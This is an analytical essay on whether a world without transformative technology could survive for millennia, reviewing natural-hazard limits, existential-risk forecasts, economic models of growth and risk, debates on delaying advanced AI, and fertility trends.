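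*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* uses the age of the Earth to estimate how often events occur that would destroy a planet or everything on it. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because few later planets would have had time to produce observers before being struck. The Earth formed rather late, which implies at most about one such event per billion years. This estimate depends on when planets formed rather than on our own survival, which could have been luck.

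### Asteroids and large eruptions

The geological record is another check on the argument. The argument would fail if a known hazard struck more often than the limits allow and killed everyone when it did.

Asteroids at least 1 km across hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, and ones at least 5 km across about once every 6 million years, according to estimates that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected. A 1 km asteroid might not cause a global catastrophe. The asteroid that probably ended the age of the dinosaurs, 66 million years ago, was about 10 km across, and ÓhÉigeartaigh reports disagreement over whether some people would survive another of that size. The long-run average implies about a 1 in 5,000 chance that an asteroid larger than 1 km will hit in the coming century, but astronomers have tracked about 95% of these asteroids, which lowers the estimate to 1 in 120,000. People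 would have to keep searching for asteroids to know the risk over thousands of years.

Volcanoes are harder to dismiss, because recent work suggests that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen once every 17,000 years, which is close to the 1 in 14,000 limit. An older estimate was one every 1.1 million years. On the newer estimate, humans have lived through about a dozen in 200,000 years, so the typical one can't be very likely to wipe us out. The largest eruption of the past 2 million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened about 74,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it, and most great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time. This evidence weakens an earlier suspicion among scientists that Toba nearly wiped out humanity.

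Flood basalt eruptions are far worse. Lava pours out over hundreds of thousands of years, and geologists believe these eruptions played a large part in three of the five great mass extinctions. They occur once every 20 to 30 million years. Nearby supernovae and gamma-ray bursts are rarer. Even if every flood basalt, every 5 km asteroid and every nearby stellar explosion killed everyone, the combined risk of extinction would be only about 1 in 4.5 million a year.

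### Whether modern civilisation is more fragile

The risk researcher Seth Baum made an important objection to this argument in 2023. As ÓhÉigeartaigh reports it, the survival record does not account for how the old hazards might interact with the weak points of modern civilisation. The ancestors who survived those hazards were foragers in small, scattered groups who did not depend on power grids or distant farms.

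A solar storm is the clearest example, because a severe one induces currents that can damage electrical networks, while a forager would have noticed only unusual lights in the sky. *Four Global Catastrophic Risks* examines four dangers, including a geomagnetic storm of this kind, a pandemic and a very large eruption (one grade below the biggest), and estimates that each occurs on average at least once every few hundred years. Humans must have survived hundreds of these events, but we learn almost nothing from that about what the next one would do to a country that depends on electricity.

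Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already conceded part of this, noting that a country might mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack and retaliate, and that modern travel could spread a disease that would once have died out locally. They reply that the old limits still show how much modern conditions would have to raise the risk. For natural disease to now have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions would have to have multiplied the danger by at least 14, and perhaps by 870.

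That is a reasonable answer about extinction, but it doesn't help with the survival of organised civilisation, which has a much shorter record. Farming societies have existed for about 10,000 years without a worldwide collapse. The formula that gave a limit of 1 in 87,000 for the species therefore makes a yearly rate of collapse above about 1 in 4,300 unlikely. The limit is only 1 in 110 for industrial society, which is about 250 years old, and about 1 in 35 for a world with nuclear weapons. These limits are so loose that anyone who argues that cities and hospitals would last has to estimate the present dangers directly.

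The objection is also weaker when applied to the survival of the species, because not everyone depends on modern systems. A summary of the 2022 tournament by the same institute and Rose Hadshar quotes forecasters who pointed to roughly 10,000 people in uncontacted tribes and 2 million in the Sahara. They were discussing whether AI could kill everyone, but the point applies to any disaster that works by breaking supply chains.

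### Estimates of the dangers that remain

The best-known estimates are in *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord, who also worked on the survival record. He estimated the chance that each of several causes would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse, over the following century.

The largest attempt to gather other people's estimates is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 experts on particular dangers or on extreme risks in general, and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting. Over four stages, they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The institute paid for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Since nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, it also rewarded participants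 for correctly predicting the others' forecasts.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as one that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The organisers worried that discussing deadly pathogens might give someone harmful ideas, so they asked about catastrophe and extinction from disease only in private surveys before and after the main tournament. The table gives the median answers, with each group of experts answering on its own subject.

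| Danger | Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Experts, extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, catastrophe by 2100 | Experts, catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.85% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 4% | 8% |
| Asteroids, eruptions and other natural events | 0.01% | 0.0043% | not reported | 0.05% | not reported |
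| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% | 6% | 9% | 20% |

Ord's total also covers climate change, other environmental damage and dangers that nobody has foreseen.

The forecasters disagree widely about engineered pathogens. The experts' figure for extinction is a hundred times the superforecasters', and Ord's is higher still. They are much closer on nuclear weapons, and all of them think a nuclear catastrophe would probably leave survivors. Dividing the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure puts the chance that such a catastrophe would cause extinction at about 2% for superforecasters and 7% for experts. Ord's numbers are similar. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over a century at about 5%, fifty times his estimate for an existential catastrophe from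 one. Their own estimate for such a war is around 3%, and they would expect it to kill billions.

### How far to trust them

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years, and nobody knows whether they can forecast as well to the end of the century. The experts knew more about the dangers, but very few of them answered some questions. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, notes that only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey, and that they were not a representative sample of their field. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) add that about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting. Many members of that movement already worry about these risks.

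The wording of a question can also affect the answer. When the institute asked members of the public to estimate the risk of extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. The tournament's participants were presumably less easily swayed, but this is a reason not to take any figure of 0.01% very literally.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion had barely moved either side of the disagreement. Ord now thinks that nuclear risk has risen, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the decay of arms control, and that climate risk has fallen because the worst emissions paths now look unlikely. He did not give new percentages for either risk.

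Newer forecasts tend to put the risk of catastrophe higher. Shulman and Thornley report that in 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus gave an 11% chance of a thermonuclear war before 2070. Metaculus's figures that year also implied a 7.6% chance that an engineered pathogen kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, more than twice the tournament experts' figure. In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in biosecurity and biology about epidemics that people cause, by accident or on purpose. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI language models reached certain capabilities. Such an epidemic might fall well short of a global catastrophe. But the 1.5% figure complicates the claim that the worst dangers still lie ahead, because a world could stop developing technology after its models had already reached those capabilities.

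### The lifespans these estimates imply

To apply the estimates to an untransformed world, we have to remove the risk from AI and convert the rest to a yearly rate. The superforecasters gave a 99% chance of avoiding extinction from any cause and a 99.62% chance of avoiding extinction through AI. If the dangers are independent, as Shulman and Thornley assume when they combine such figures, the chance of avoiding all the others is 99 divided by 99.62, or 99.38%. That leaves a risk of 0.62% over 78 years, which is about 1 in 12,500 a year.

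Another way is to add up only the dangers in the table. This gives a much lower figure for the superforecasters, because the dangers they were asked about make up less than half of their total. The last column below also leaves out engineered pathogens, to represent a world where nobody ever learns to make pathogens much worse than today's.

| Event and forecaster | Yearly rate, total without AI | Yearly rate, listed dangers without AI | Yearly rate, listed dangers without AI or engineered pathogens |
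|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe, Ord | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 83,000 |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 97,000 |
| Extinction, experts | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Catastrophe, experts | 1 in 820 | 1 in 640 | 1 in 850 |

(The experts' catastrophe figures do not quite add up, because each is the median answer of a different group of people.)

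At a constant extinction rate of 1 in 97,000 a year, a world lasts 97,000 years on average and has an even chance of lasting about 67,000. At the experts' rate of 1 in 14,000, it has an even chance of lasting nearly 10,000 years. If we remove only AI from the experts' total, the average falls to 2,500 years. The persistence view therefore depends heavily on whether a world near today's level already has the biology to make a pathogen that could kill everyone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, a 2023 analysis of whether faster science is worth its dangers, assumes that nobody can make one yet. It also calculates, from the tournament's forecasts, the chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction if one happened, which is 0.2% according to the superforecasters and 3.9% according to the experts.

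Leaving out new technology changes the rates of catastrophe little, because most of the risk comes from nuclear weapons and natural disease, which an untransformed world would still have. If those rates stayed the same and the world recovered each time, about 7 to 16 events in 10,000 years would each kill more than a tenth of humanity. The case that such a world could last is therefore fairly strong if "lasting" means that humans survive, but weak if it means that they avoid catastrophe altogether.

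Nobody in the tournament was asked to imagine a world whose technology had stopped, so these rates could be too high or too low for such a world. Shulman and Thornley mention that most nuclear risk may come from future inventions that would make a country doubt it could strike back after an attack. A world without those inventions would be safer than the forecasts suggest. But Williams reports that most forecasters expected technology to provide more ways of fighting disease, and a stalled world would have only the vaccines and drugs it could already make.

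### What the view must still show

Even the lowest of these rates covers only some of the ways such a world could fail. The tournament's definition of catastrophe requires mass death within five years, so it excludes a population that shrinks for centuries because people have few children, or an economy that slowly runs short of phosphate or copper.

*Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) illustrates the first problem by projecting forward the recent fall in the number of young children per adult. On that trend, the last humans would die in 2394. The projection shows that a world can head towards extinction without war or plague, though a five-year trend extended over 369 years is not a forecast. The paper also cites the science writer Henry Gee, who expects humans to die out within 10,000 years. His reasons include contraception, the cost of raising children and our reliance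 on a narrow range of crops.

To argue that a world without transformative technology could last thousands of years, a defender has to show that birth rates would settle close to the level that keeps a population constant, that people could keep supplying energy and materials with methods they already know, and that governments could hold nuclear weapons for millennia with a much lower risk of war than the forecasters expect this century. Transformative technology might have solved any of these problems, but a world without it would need better institutions, different habits or more careful use of what it has.

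## The case that it would end in catastrophe or in transformation

Every forecast above puts the yearly hazard above zero, and a world with a constant hazard above zero eventually suffers the catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) build an economic theory on this fact in *Existential Risk and Growth*, and argue that a world that stops developing technology keeps the dangers it already has, so stopping cannot keep it safe forever. Bostrom doubts that a world could stop at all, because over thousands of years somebody would probably develop the missing technology. If both arguments are right, a world without transformative technology cannot last indefinitely.

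### Why stopping leaves a permanent hazard

In the simplest version of the theory, the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count human-caused catastrophes that bring extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. Each level of technology has its own mixture of dangers and defences. For example, many people may know how to engineer a pathogen at one level, while doctors at another may be able to detect a new disease early and produce a vaccine quickly. The hazard can therefore rise or fall as technology advances, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that it never reaches zero.

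The survival formula given earlier still applies, with the hazard now added up over all future time:

chance of surviving forever = exp(−X), where X = ∫ δ(t) dt from now to infinity.

Here δ(t) is the hazard in year *t*. The chance is above zero if X is finite and zero if X is infinite. Roughly speaking, X is finite only if the hazard falls towards zero fast enough.

Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and then follows 0.1%/(1 + t/500)², where t is in years. It falls to a quarter of its original level after 500 years and a ninth after 1,000. The hazard summed over all time is 0.001 × 500, or 0.5, which leaves a 61% chance of surviving forever. Without the square, the hazard still falls every year, but so slowly that the sum grows without limit.

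| Hazard in year *t* | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years | Survives 1 million years | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, constant | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 0.1%/(1 + t/500) | 58% | 22% | 2% | 0 |
| 0.1%/(1 + t/500)² | 72% | 62% | 61% | 61% |

A world that stops at one level of technology has a constant hazard, as in the top row, even if it was on a path to safety before it stopped. If a world on the bottom path stopped after 500 years, it would keep a hazard of 0.025% a year, and catastrophe would come after another 4,000 years on average.

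Returning to an earlier level of technology would not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might fall at first, since nobody had nuclear weapons then. But people would have to repeat the following century's nuclear standoffs, heavy industrialisation and biological discoveries, and if this cycle recurred enough times, it would presumably end in catastrophe.

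The theory also implies that passing through dangerous levels quickly is safer. A level with a hazard of 0.1% a year carries a 2% risk if the world spends 20 years there, and an 18% risk if it spends 200.

### Why richer societies might buy more safety

None of this shows that the hazard will actually fall as technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason why it might, even if each new technology is dangerous in itself. In their second model, people can give up some consumption to reduce the hazard, for instance by banning a risky production process or paying to monitor for new diseases. If *A* is the most they could consume and *x* is the share they actually consume, the hazard is

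δ = c × Aᵐ × xⁿ,

where *c* is a constant, *m* measures how much danger technology adds, and *n* measures how well sacrifices reduce it. The model requires *n* to be larger than *m*. In the authors' worked example *m* is 1 and *n* is 2, so doubling *A* doubles the hazard, while halving *x* cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology but kept its old level of consumption would halve its hazard.

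Poor people gain a lot from extra consumption, so at first they adopt dangerous technologies as they arrive, and the hazard rises. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend a growing share of their income on safety, and the hazard falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some have found one for pollution.

Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, a person who becomes twice as rich values another dollar half as much, and the hazard eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow, as in the middle row of the table. If γ is above 1, the value of another dollar drops faster, the hazard eventually falls by a constant percentage each year, and survival is possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner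 use 1.5, which they consider a central estimate.

In one example, technology improves by 2% a year, and the hazard of catastrophe is about 0.1% a year today. The hazard starts to fall in about 25 years, and in the long run it halves roughly every 170 years. Consumption then grows by only 0.8% a year, because the rest of the growth goes into safety. The chance of surviving forever, counting from today, is about 65%.

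The growing world therefore runs a total risk of 35%. A world that stopped today and kept the 0.1% annual hazard would run the same risk in about 430 years. The 0.1% is an assumption, chosen to match a figure in the Stern Review, a 2007 British government report on the economics of climate change. If the stopped world's hazard were instead 1 in 97,000 a year, the superforecasters' rate for extinction without AI or engineered pathogens, the total risk would take about 42,000 years to reach 35%.

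In this model, a world without new technology also stops becoming safer. It could reduce its hazard by consuming less, but to keep the total hazard over all time finite it would have to keep cutting consumption towards zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilisation.

### Lowering the hazard without new technology

The assumption that safety always requires giving up consumption does not hold for some dangers. Two nuclear powers could scrap most of their warheads without any new invention, and may save money by doing so. Better relations between governments or more careful laboratory work could also reduce danger without new technology.

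Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves independently of technology. The hazard is *A* × *x*, where *x* now stands for policies and tools that become more effective with time, so that *x* = 1/(1 + *t*)². They use it to show that faster progress can be harmful. The total hazard is finite if *A* grows more slowly than *t*, but infinite if *A* grows faster, which makes catastrophe certain. A stagnant world can also survive in this example. If *A* stays at 1 forever, the total hazard is 1, which leaves a 37% chance of never having a catastrophe.

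So stagnation rules out permanent survival only if there is some minimum hazard that policy cannot remove. There probably is one, since people in a disarmed world would still know how to build nuclear weapons, and in any year some government might decide to do so. Suppose disarmament and other measures reduced the hazard from 0.1% to 0.001% a year, and it then stayed there. The world would have an even chance of lasting about 69,000 years. To survive forever, it would have to keep making rearmament less likely.

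Bostrom uses "technology" to mean any useful information that people can pass on, including institutions and even rules for running a meeting, so a world that keeps improving its treaties is still developing technology. But it could still be an untransformed world, because better treaties and slightly better vaccines need not change the human condition radically. The theory shows that a world that has completely stopped developing technology cannot last forever, but this does not rule out an untransformed world that lasts by continuing to make small improvements.

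Even a world whose technology stood still might last a very long time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that the hazard at a low level of technology could be arbitrarily small, so the average wait for a catastrophe could be arbitrarily long. They also describe a case in which progress shortens civilisation's life expectancy. If γ is below 1, people never spend enough on safety, and the hazard settles at a constant level that may be higher than the level in a less advanced world. With a hazard of one in a million a year, a world has an even chance of lasting 690,000 years, about twice as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. Over the next 10,000 years, the size of the hazard matters far more than whether it would add up to infinity over all time.

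### State risk and transition risk

The argument so far concerns state risk, which builds up over time. Countries that keep nuclear missiles ready to launch face this kind of risk, because every additional year brings another chance of a false alarm or a war. Transition risk, the danger of making a change, does not build up this way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in conference slides also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, give the example of building an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate. If the AI turned out to be harmless, the danger would be over.

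The economist Charles Jones has modelled this kind of danger as Russian roulette, in which each step forward carries a fixed chance of disaster. In this model, the total risk of reaching a given level of technology does not depend on the speed of progress. Doubling the number of inventions a year doubles the yearly hazard but halves the time needed to reach that level.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a more general formula, in which the hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to some power. Slower progress is safer if the power is above 1, because inventions are then more dangerous when many arrive together, and faster progress is safer if the power is below 1. They add that a government's response can change these results, because one safety measure may protect against several experiments at once. For example, monitoring sewage for new diseases costs the same whether one laboratory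 or ten are doing dangerous work.

In every version, however, the transition risk disappears if progress stops completely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that stopping is then "always the safest path of all".

The present world faces both kinds of risk, so which is worse depends on their sizes. Suppose that reaching a permanently safe world would take ten inventions, each with a 3% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 26%. If the world stopped before the first invention and faced a 0.01% risk of such a catastrophe each year, it would take about 3,000 years to accumulate the same total. At 0.001% a year, it would take about 30,000. In either case, someone who cared mainly about the next few centuries would want to stop, while someone who cared equally about all future time would want to continue, provided that the world after the ten inventions really was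 safe.

In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter article, quotes their reasoning that permanent stagnation can reduce transition risk, but that the safest growth rate stays above zero if there is any state risk. The article uses this to argue against slowing down in general, and says that freezing progress "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe". That is correct if the hazard stays constant, but the catastrophe could come in a century or in a million years.

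### Stopping at a dangerous level

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a related argument in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He worries that growth could stall after people learn to make very destructive weapons but before they learn to defend against them. He compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without a rope. A climber who stays still will tire and fall, so the only safe course is to reach the top.

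A level of technology can also be unsustainable for reasons other than weapons. MacAskill considers a world whose technology had stopped advancing in the 1920s. It would have depended on coal and oil, with no good way to replace them, and people would have kept warming the climate until the fuel ran short.

His argument makes the timing of stagnation important. Medieval farmers had no technology that could kill everyone, so a world that stopped there would have faced little human-caused risk of extinction. A world that stopped in 1960 would have kept its hydrogen bombs but could not have built solar panels cheap enough to replace coal. One that stopped today would have those solar panels, but its scientists would also know much more about altering viruses. Whether a society should keep developing technology depends on whether doing so can eventually make it safe.

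### Whether progress would make the world safer

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad is sceptical of the idea that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which risk is high for a few centuries and then falls to a very low level. People who believe this usually think that risk is high now because new technologies are so destructive. Thorstad replies that future technologies will probably be much more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise.

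Thorstad also shows that the idea depends on the dangerous period being short. If the risk is 20% a century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two dangerous centuries but only an 11% chance of surviving ten. The later risk must also be extremely low for humanity to have a very long future. In his most favourable example it is 0.01% a century, two thousand times lower than during the dangerous period.

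One proposed reason for such a fall is that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united. Thorstad observes that two countries already each contain over 15% of the world's people. Even if a country with only 5% began to care about everyone instead of only its own citizens, it would be trying to protect just twenty times as many people. That might lead it to spend more on safety, but it is hard to see how it would make the world two thousand times safer.

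Thorstad calls the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he doubts it too. He objects that in an earlier model, which Aschenbrenner published in 2020, consumption creates the danger, while most people who worry about extinction blame technologies such as AI and synthetic biology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model answers this objection, and it does let technology raise the hazard directly.

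Another of his objections, which applies to both models, is that money and labour may not be enough to ensure safety, because the necessary technology may itself be dangerous. No amount of work with present tools would stop a very large asteroid. A system that could deflect one away from the Earth could also send one towards it, and some people who worry greatly about extinction oppose developing it for that reason.

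Governments also may not buy the right amount of safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that they eventually will, but concede that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of growth. The economist and politician Andrew Leigh argues in an Australian Treasury lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (2026), that policy might stay bad because a company or country keeps much of the profit from a dangerous new capability, while the benefits of defending against it go mostly to other countries and future generations. He therefore expects too much investment in capabilities and too little in defences. A commenter in a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, argues that governments may spend money on dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich their citizens are.

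Spending figures give some support to both sides. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. They think total spending on safety is much higher, because the estimate leaves out the cost of regulations and of projects with other main aims. Three centuries ago, people spent nothing on preventing human-caused extinction, so spending has risen with wealth. But Leigh reports that Jones calculated it would be worth spending over 8% of world output on reducing the risk from AI, even if people cared only about themselves. Actual spending is far below that.

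If Thorstad is right, transformation may not prevent catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that catastrophe is certain at any speed of progress if the hazard never falls towards zero. An untransformed world would then be no worse off in the very long run, and it might last much longer if the technologies it never developed were the most dangerous ones. Thorstad's doubts therefore weaken the claim that a world should keep developing technology to survive, although stagnation would not be safe either.

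### Why a plateau might not hold

All these comparisons assume that people could keep a world untransformed if they wanted to. Bostrom thinks this is unlikely. In his Technological Completion Conjecture, he proposes that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. In his view, funding one field instead of another may delay a capability by decades or centuries, but general advances eventually make even neglected research easy.

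Anyone who expects a permanent plateau must therefore explain why the work would stop or fail. Bostrom argues that physical limits are a poor explanation, because the laws of nature seem to allow radical changes such as much longer lives or machines more intelligent than humans. Difficulty is not a much better explanation, because a goal that requires many hard but feasible steps could still be reached over thousands of years. He asks people who doubt these technologies will arrive whether they mean not in 50 years, not in 200, or not even in 10,000.

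He does describe one kind of difficulty that could last. Perhaps every route to a radically different condition requires an enormously complex system that must work perfectly the first time, so engineers cannot test its parts separately or learn from failures. The sociologist Charles Perrow has argued that safety mechanisms can make such systems even more complex and so more likely to fail. But past radical changes, such as farming and industry, came through small improvements, and it would be surprising if every further change were different.

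People might also choose to stop developing new technology. According to Bostrom, they would first have to oppose it strongly enough to overcome the present momentum of research. Every country would then have to take part, since a single government or secret group could continue the work. The ban would also have to hold for tens of thousands of years, through changes of government, religion and taste. Finally, it would have to be achieved without methods that themselves transform the human condition. A world government that used technology to control people's thoughts, or constantly watched everyone to steer the development of society, might change life so much that the plateau would already have ended.

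Bostrom thinks a lasting plateau is unlikely but concedes that a very stable political order could sustain one. Baum and colleagues also think it unlikely but do not rule it out.

These arguments make a permanent plateau improbable, but they are less informative about how safe one would be. That would depend partly on why technological progress had stopped. A global authority strong enough to prevent forbidden research everywhere for 10,000 years could probably control nuclear weapons as well. Its subjects might live under a tyranny, but their yearly risk of nuclear war could be much lower than today's. If instead research stopped because countries had become too poor or disorganised to continue it, they might also be unable to guard the weapons they had inherited. Today's hazard rates could therefore be far too high or far too low for a world that had gone thousands of years without transformative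 technology.

### Running short of researchers

Technology might also stall without anyone choosing to stop it. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones studies what happens to innovation when the population shrinks. New ideas come from people, so fewer people produce fewer ideas. In a simple form of his model,

yearly growth of technology = k × N / Aᵇ,

where *k* is a constant, *N* is the population, *A* is the level of technology, and *b* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates.

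Suppose technology now improves by 2% a year, the population falls by 1% a year, and *b* is 3. Technology then approaches a ceiling of (1 + 3 × 0.02/0.01)^(1/3) ≈ 1.9 times its present level. This plateau would not last either, because the population would shrink from 8 billion to about 360,000 in 1,000 years. Jones calls this outcome an "Empty Planet", in which living standards stop rising while the population gradually vanishes.

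A world whose population settled at a constant size would come much closer to a plateau. With the same starting growth and the same *b*, technology would be about four times its present level after 1,000 years and only about eight times after 10,000. Progress would never quite stop, but it would become hardly noticeable within a lifetime. Such a world needs no ban or global government, so it avoids most of Bostrom's objections.

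The constant-population world would not satisfy Trammell and Aschenbrenner's condition for surviving forever, however. They calculate how fast technology must grow for safety spending to make the total hazard finite. If technology eventually grows in proportion to time *t* raised to some power, that power must be above 5, using the values from their worked example. In this world it is only a third.

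Jones's model describes an economy's average productivity, which is a poor guide to any single invention. An economy with eight times today's level of technology might or might not have a drug that stops ageing. The slowdown also depends on people doing the research. In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic model of AI development, a laboratory's AI systems speed up work on their successors, so the pace of progress no longer depends only on the number of people. A falling population makes a long plateau more plausible than Bostrom's argument suggests, but mainly in a world that never builds machines capable of research.

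### The cost of waiting for advanced AI

Proposals to delay advanced AI raise the same choice today. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who must choose between a dangerous operation and a risk of death that builds up slowly. He assumes people now have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligent AI, if it went well, could raise this to 1,400 by curing ageing. Building it would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. If safety research gradually reduces the danger, he finds that the best delay is usually under ten years. But Bostrom counts only people already alive. On his figures they die at about 2.5% a year while they wait, which is 25 times the 0.1% hazard that Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume for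 civilisation as a whole. Counting future generations could justify much longer delays, since they would lose far more from extinction than from a late start.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They want a global ban on advanced AI and on research into better algorithms, because they consider disaster almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Gan looks at much shorter delays. A pause removes the danger of creating a stronger system, but the systems already in use remain dangerous, so the value of a pause depends on how much protection safety research provides in the meantime. In a scenario that uses risk estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Putting safety research first and delaying development by at most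 a year reduces that chance to 8% if the research is productive enough. If the research is much less productive, limiting the danger to the same level could take years of delay.

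## Whether low birth rates would last

A world that stays near today's technology escapes the Malthusian trap only while people have few children. Bostrom doubts this could last. If today's social and economic conditions were "magically frozen", he writes, "Malthus would eventually be vindicated". Many demographers and economists now worry about the opposite problem, a population that shrinks for centuries because people have too few children to replace themselves. To last for thousands of years, a world would have to avoid both the Malthusian trap and this long decline.

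### How large families could take over

Bostrom argues that evolution would eventually end low birth rates if conditions stayed the same. Human instincts took shape before modern contraception existed, and people today have far fewer children than they could raise. Some still want large families, because of their genes or their upbringing, and they leave more descendants than everyone else. If those descendants share the wish, it becomes more common with every generation. Given enough time, Bostrom expects people to evolve a strong desire for big families, an aversion to contraceptives and perhaps a reluctance to spend years in education. The population would then grow until resources limited it again.

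Genes would take many generations to have this effect, but beliefs can spread faster. His example is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect whose members oppose birth control and see large families as a sign of divine blessing. According to research from 1985, the average Hutterite woman had nine children, and the sect grew even though many members left. The Amish and ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Jews are better-known religious groups with large families.

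A small group can overtake a large one within a few centuries. Suppose the world has 10 billion people, of whom 99.9% belong to groups that shrink by 1% a year and 0.1% to a group that grows by 2% a year. The majority starts out 999 times as large, and the ratio falls by about 3% a year, so the two are equal after (ln 999)/0.03, or about 230 years. Each then has about a billion members. If the growing group kept up that rate, the world would have 10 billion people again about 340 years from the start, and 100 billion after about 460.

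But people leave such groups. If a generation is 30 years, growth of 2% a year means that each woman has about 1.8 daughters who grow up. If 36% of each generation leave, the group grows by only 0.5% a year and takes about 460 years to match the rest of the population, not counting former members and their descendants. If more than 45% leave, the group shrinks too. The table assumes that people who leave adopt the majority's birth rate.

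| Share of each generation that leaves | Growth of the group per year | World population stops falling | Lowest world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2% | after about 210 years | 1.9 billion |
| 36% | 0.5% | after about 460 years | 300 million |
| 48% | −0.2% | never | no lower limit |

### Whether children inherit family size

The first row resembles a forecast by Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*. The United Nations assumed at the time that once a country's fertility had fallen, it would fluctuate around a fixed long-term average. Collins and Page replaced this assumption with a formula that animal breeders use:

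change in fertility per generation = h² × (θ − f).

Here *f* is the average number of children per woman, and θ is the average number of children in the family that a child comes from. θ is larger than *f* because large families contain more of the children. If half of all women have one child and half have three, *f* is 2, but three-quarters of the children come from families of three, so θ is 2.5. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in family size that comes from genetic differences. If it is 0.3, the next generation would have 2.15 children per woman.

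Studies of twins and families in modern populations mostly put the heritability of fertility between 0.2 and 0.4, and Collins and Page used 0.3. They project a world fertility rate of 2.21 children per woman at the end of this century, compared with 1.82 under the UN's method. World population reaches 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion. Fertility rises to 2.46 in Europe and 2.67 in North America.

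Their formula adds a timescale to Bostrom's argument and sets no upper limit on fertility. They assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts, in which θ is always one more than *f*. Fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per generation, regardless of its current level. A country with 1.5 children per woman would pass replacement in 60 years and reach 3 children per woman in 150.

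So far the formula has been a poor guide. Japan's fertility fell below replacement in 1974, and the formula implies a rise of about 0.45 children by 2019, but fertility fell to 1.36. Collins and Richards (2012), in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, proposed that a recent rise in fertility in developed countries was the start of a broad increase towards levels above replacement. Other researchers had found a similar recovery in the most developed countries in data for 2005, but *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely* (Weil, 2024) shows that it had vanished by 2019.

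Collins and Page explicitly assumed that no new custom or change in conditions would lower fertility further. Over the past half century, such changes have easily outweighed selection. The economist Robin Hanson took up the question in *How Long Will Population Fall?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, and one of the two researchers conceded in reply that it was fair to ask whether selection would bring fertility back above replacement.

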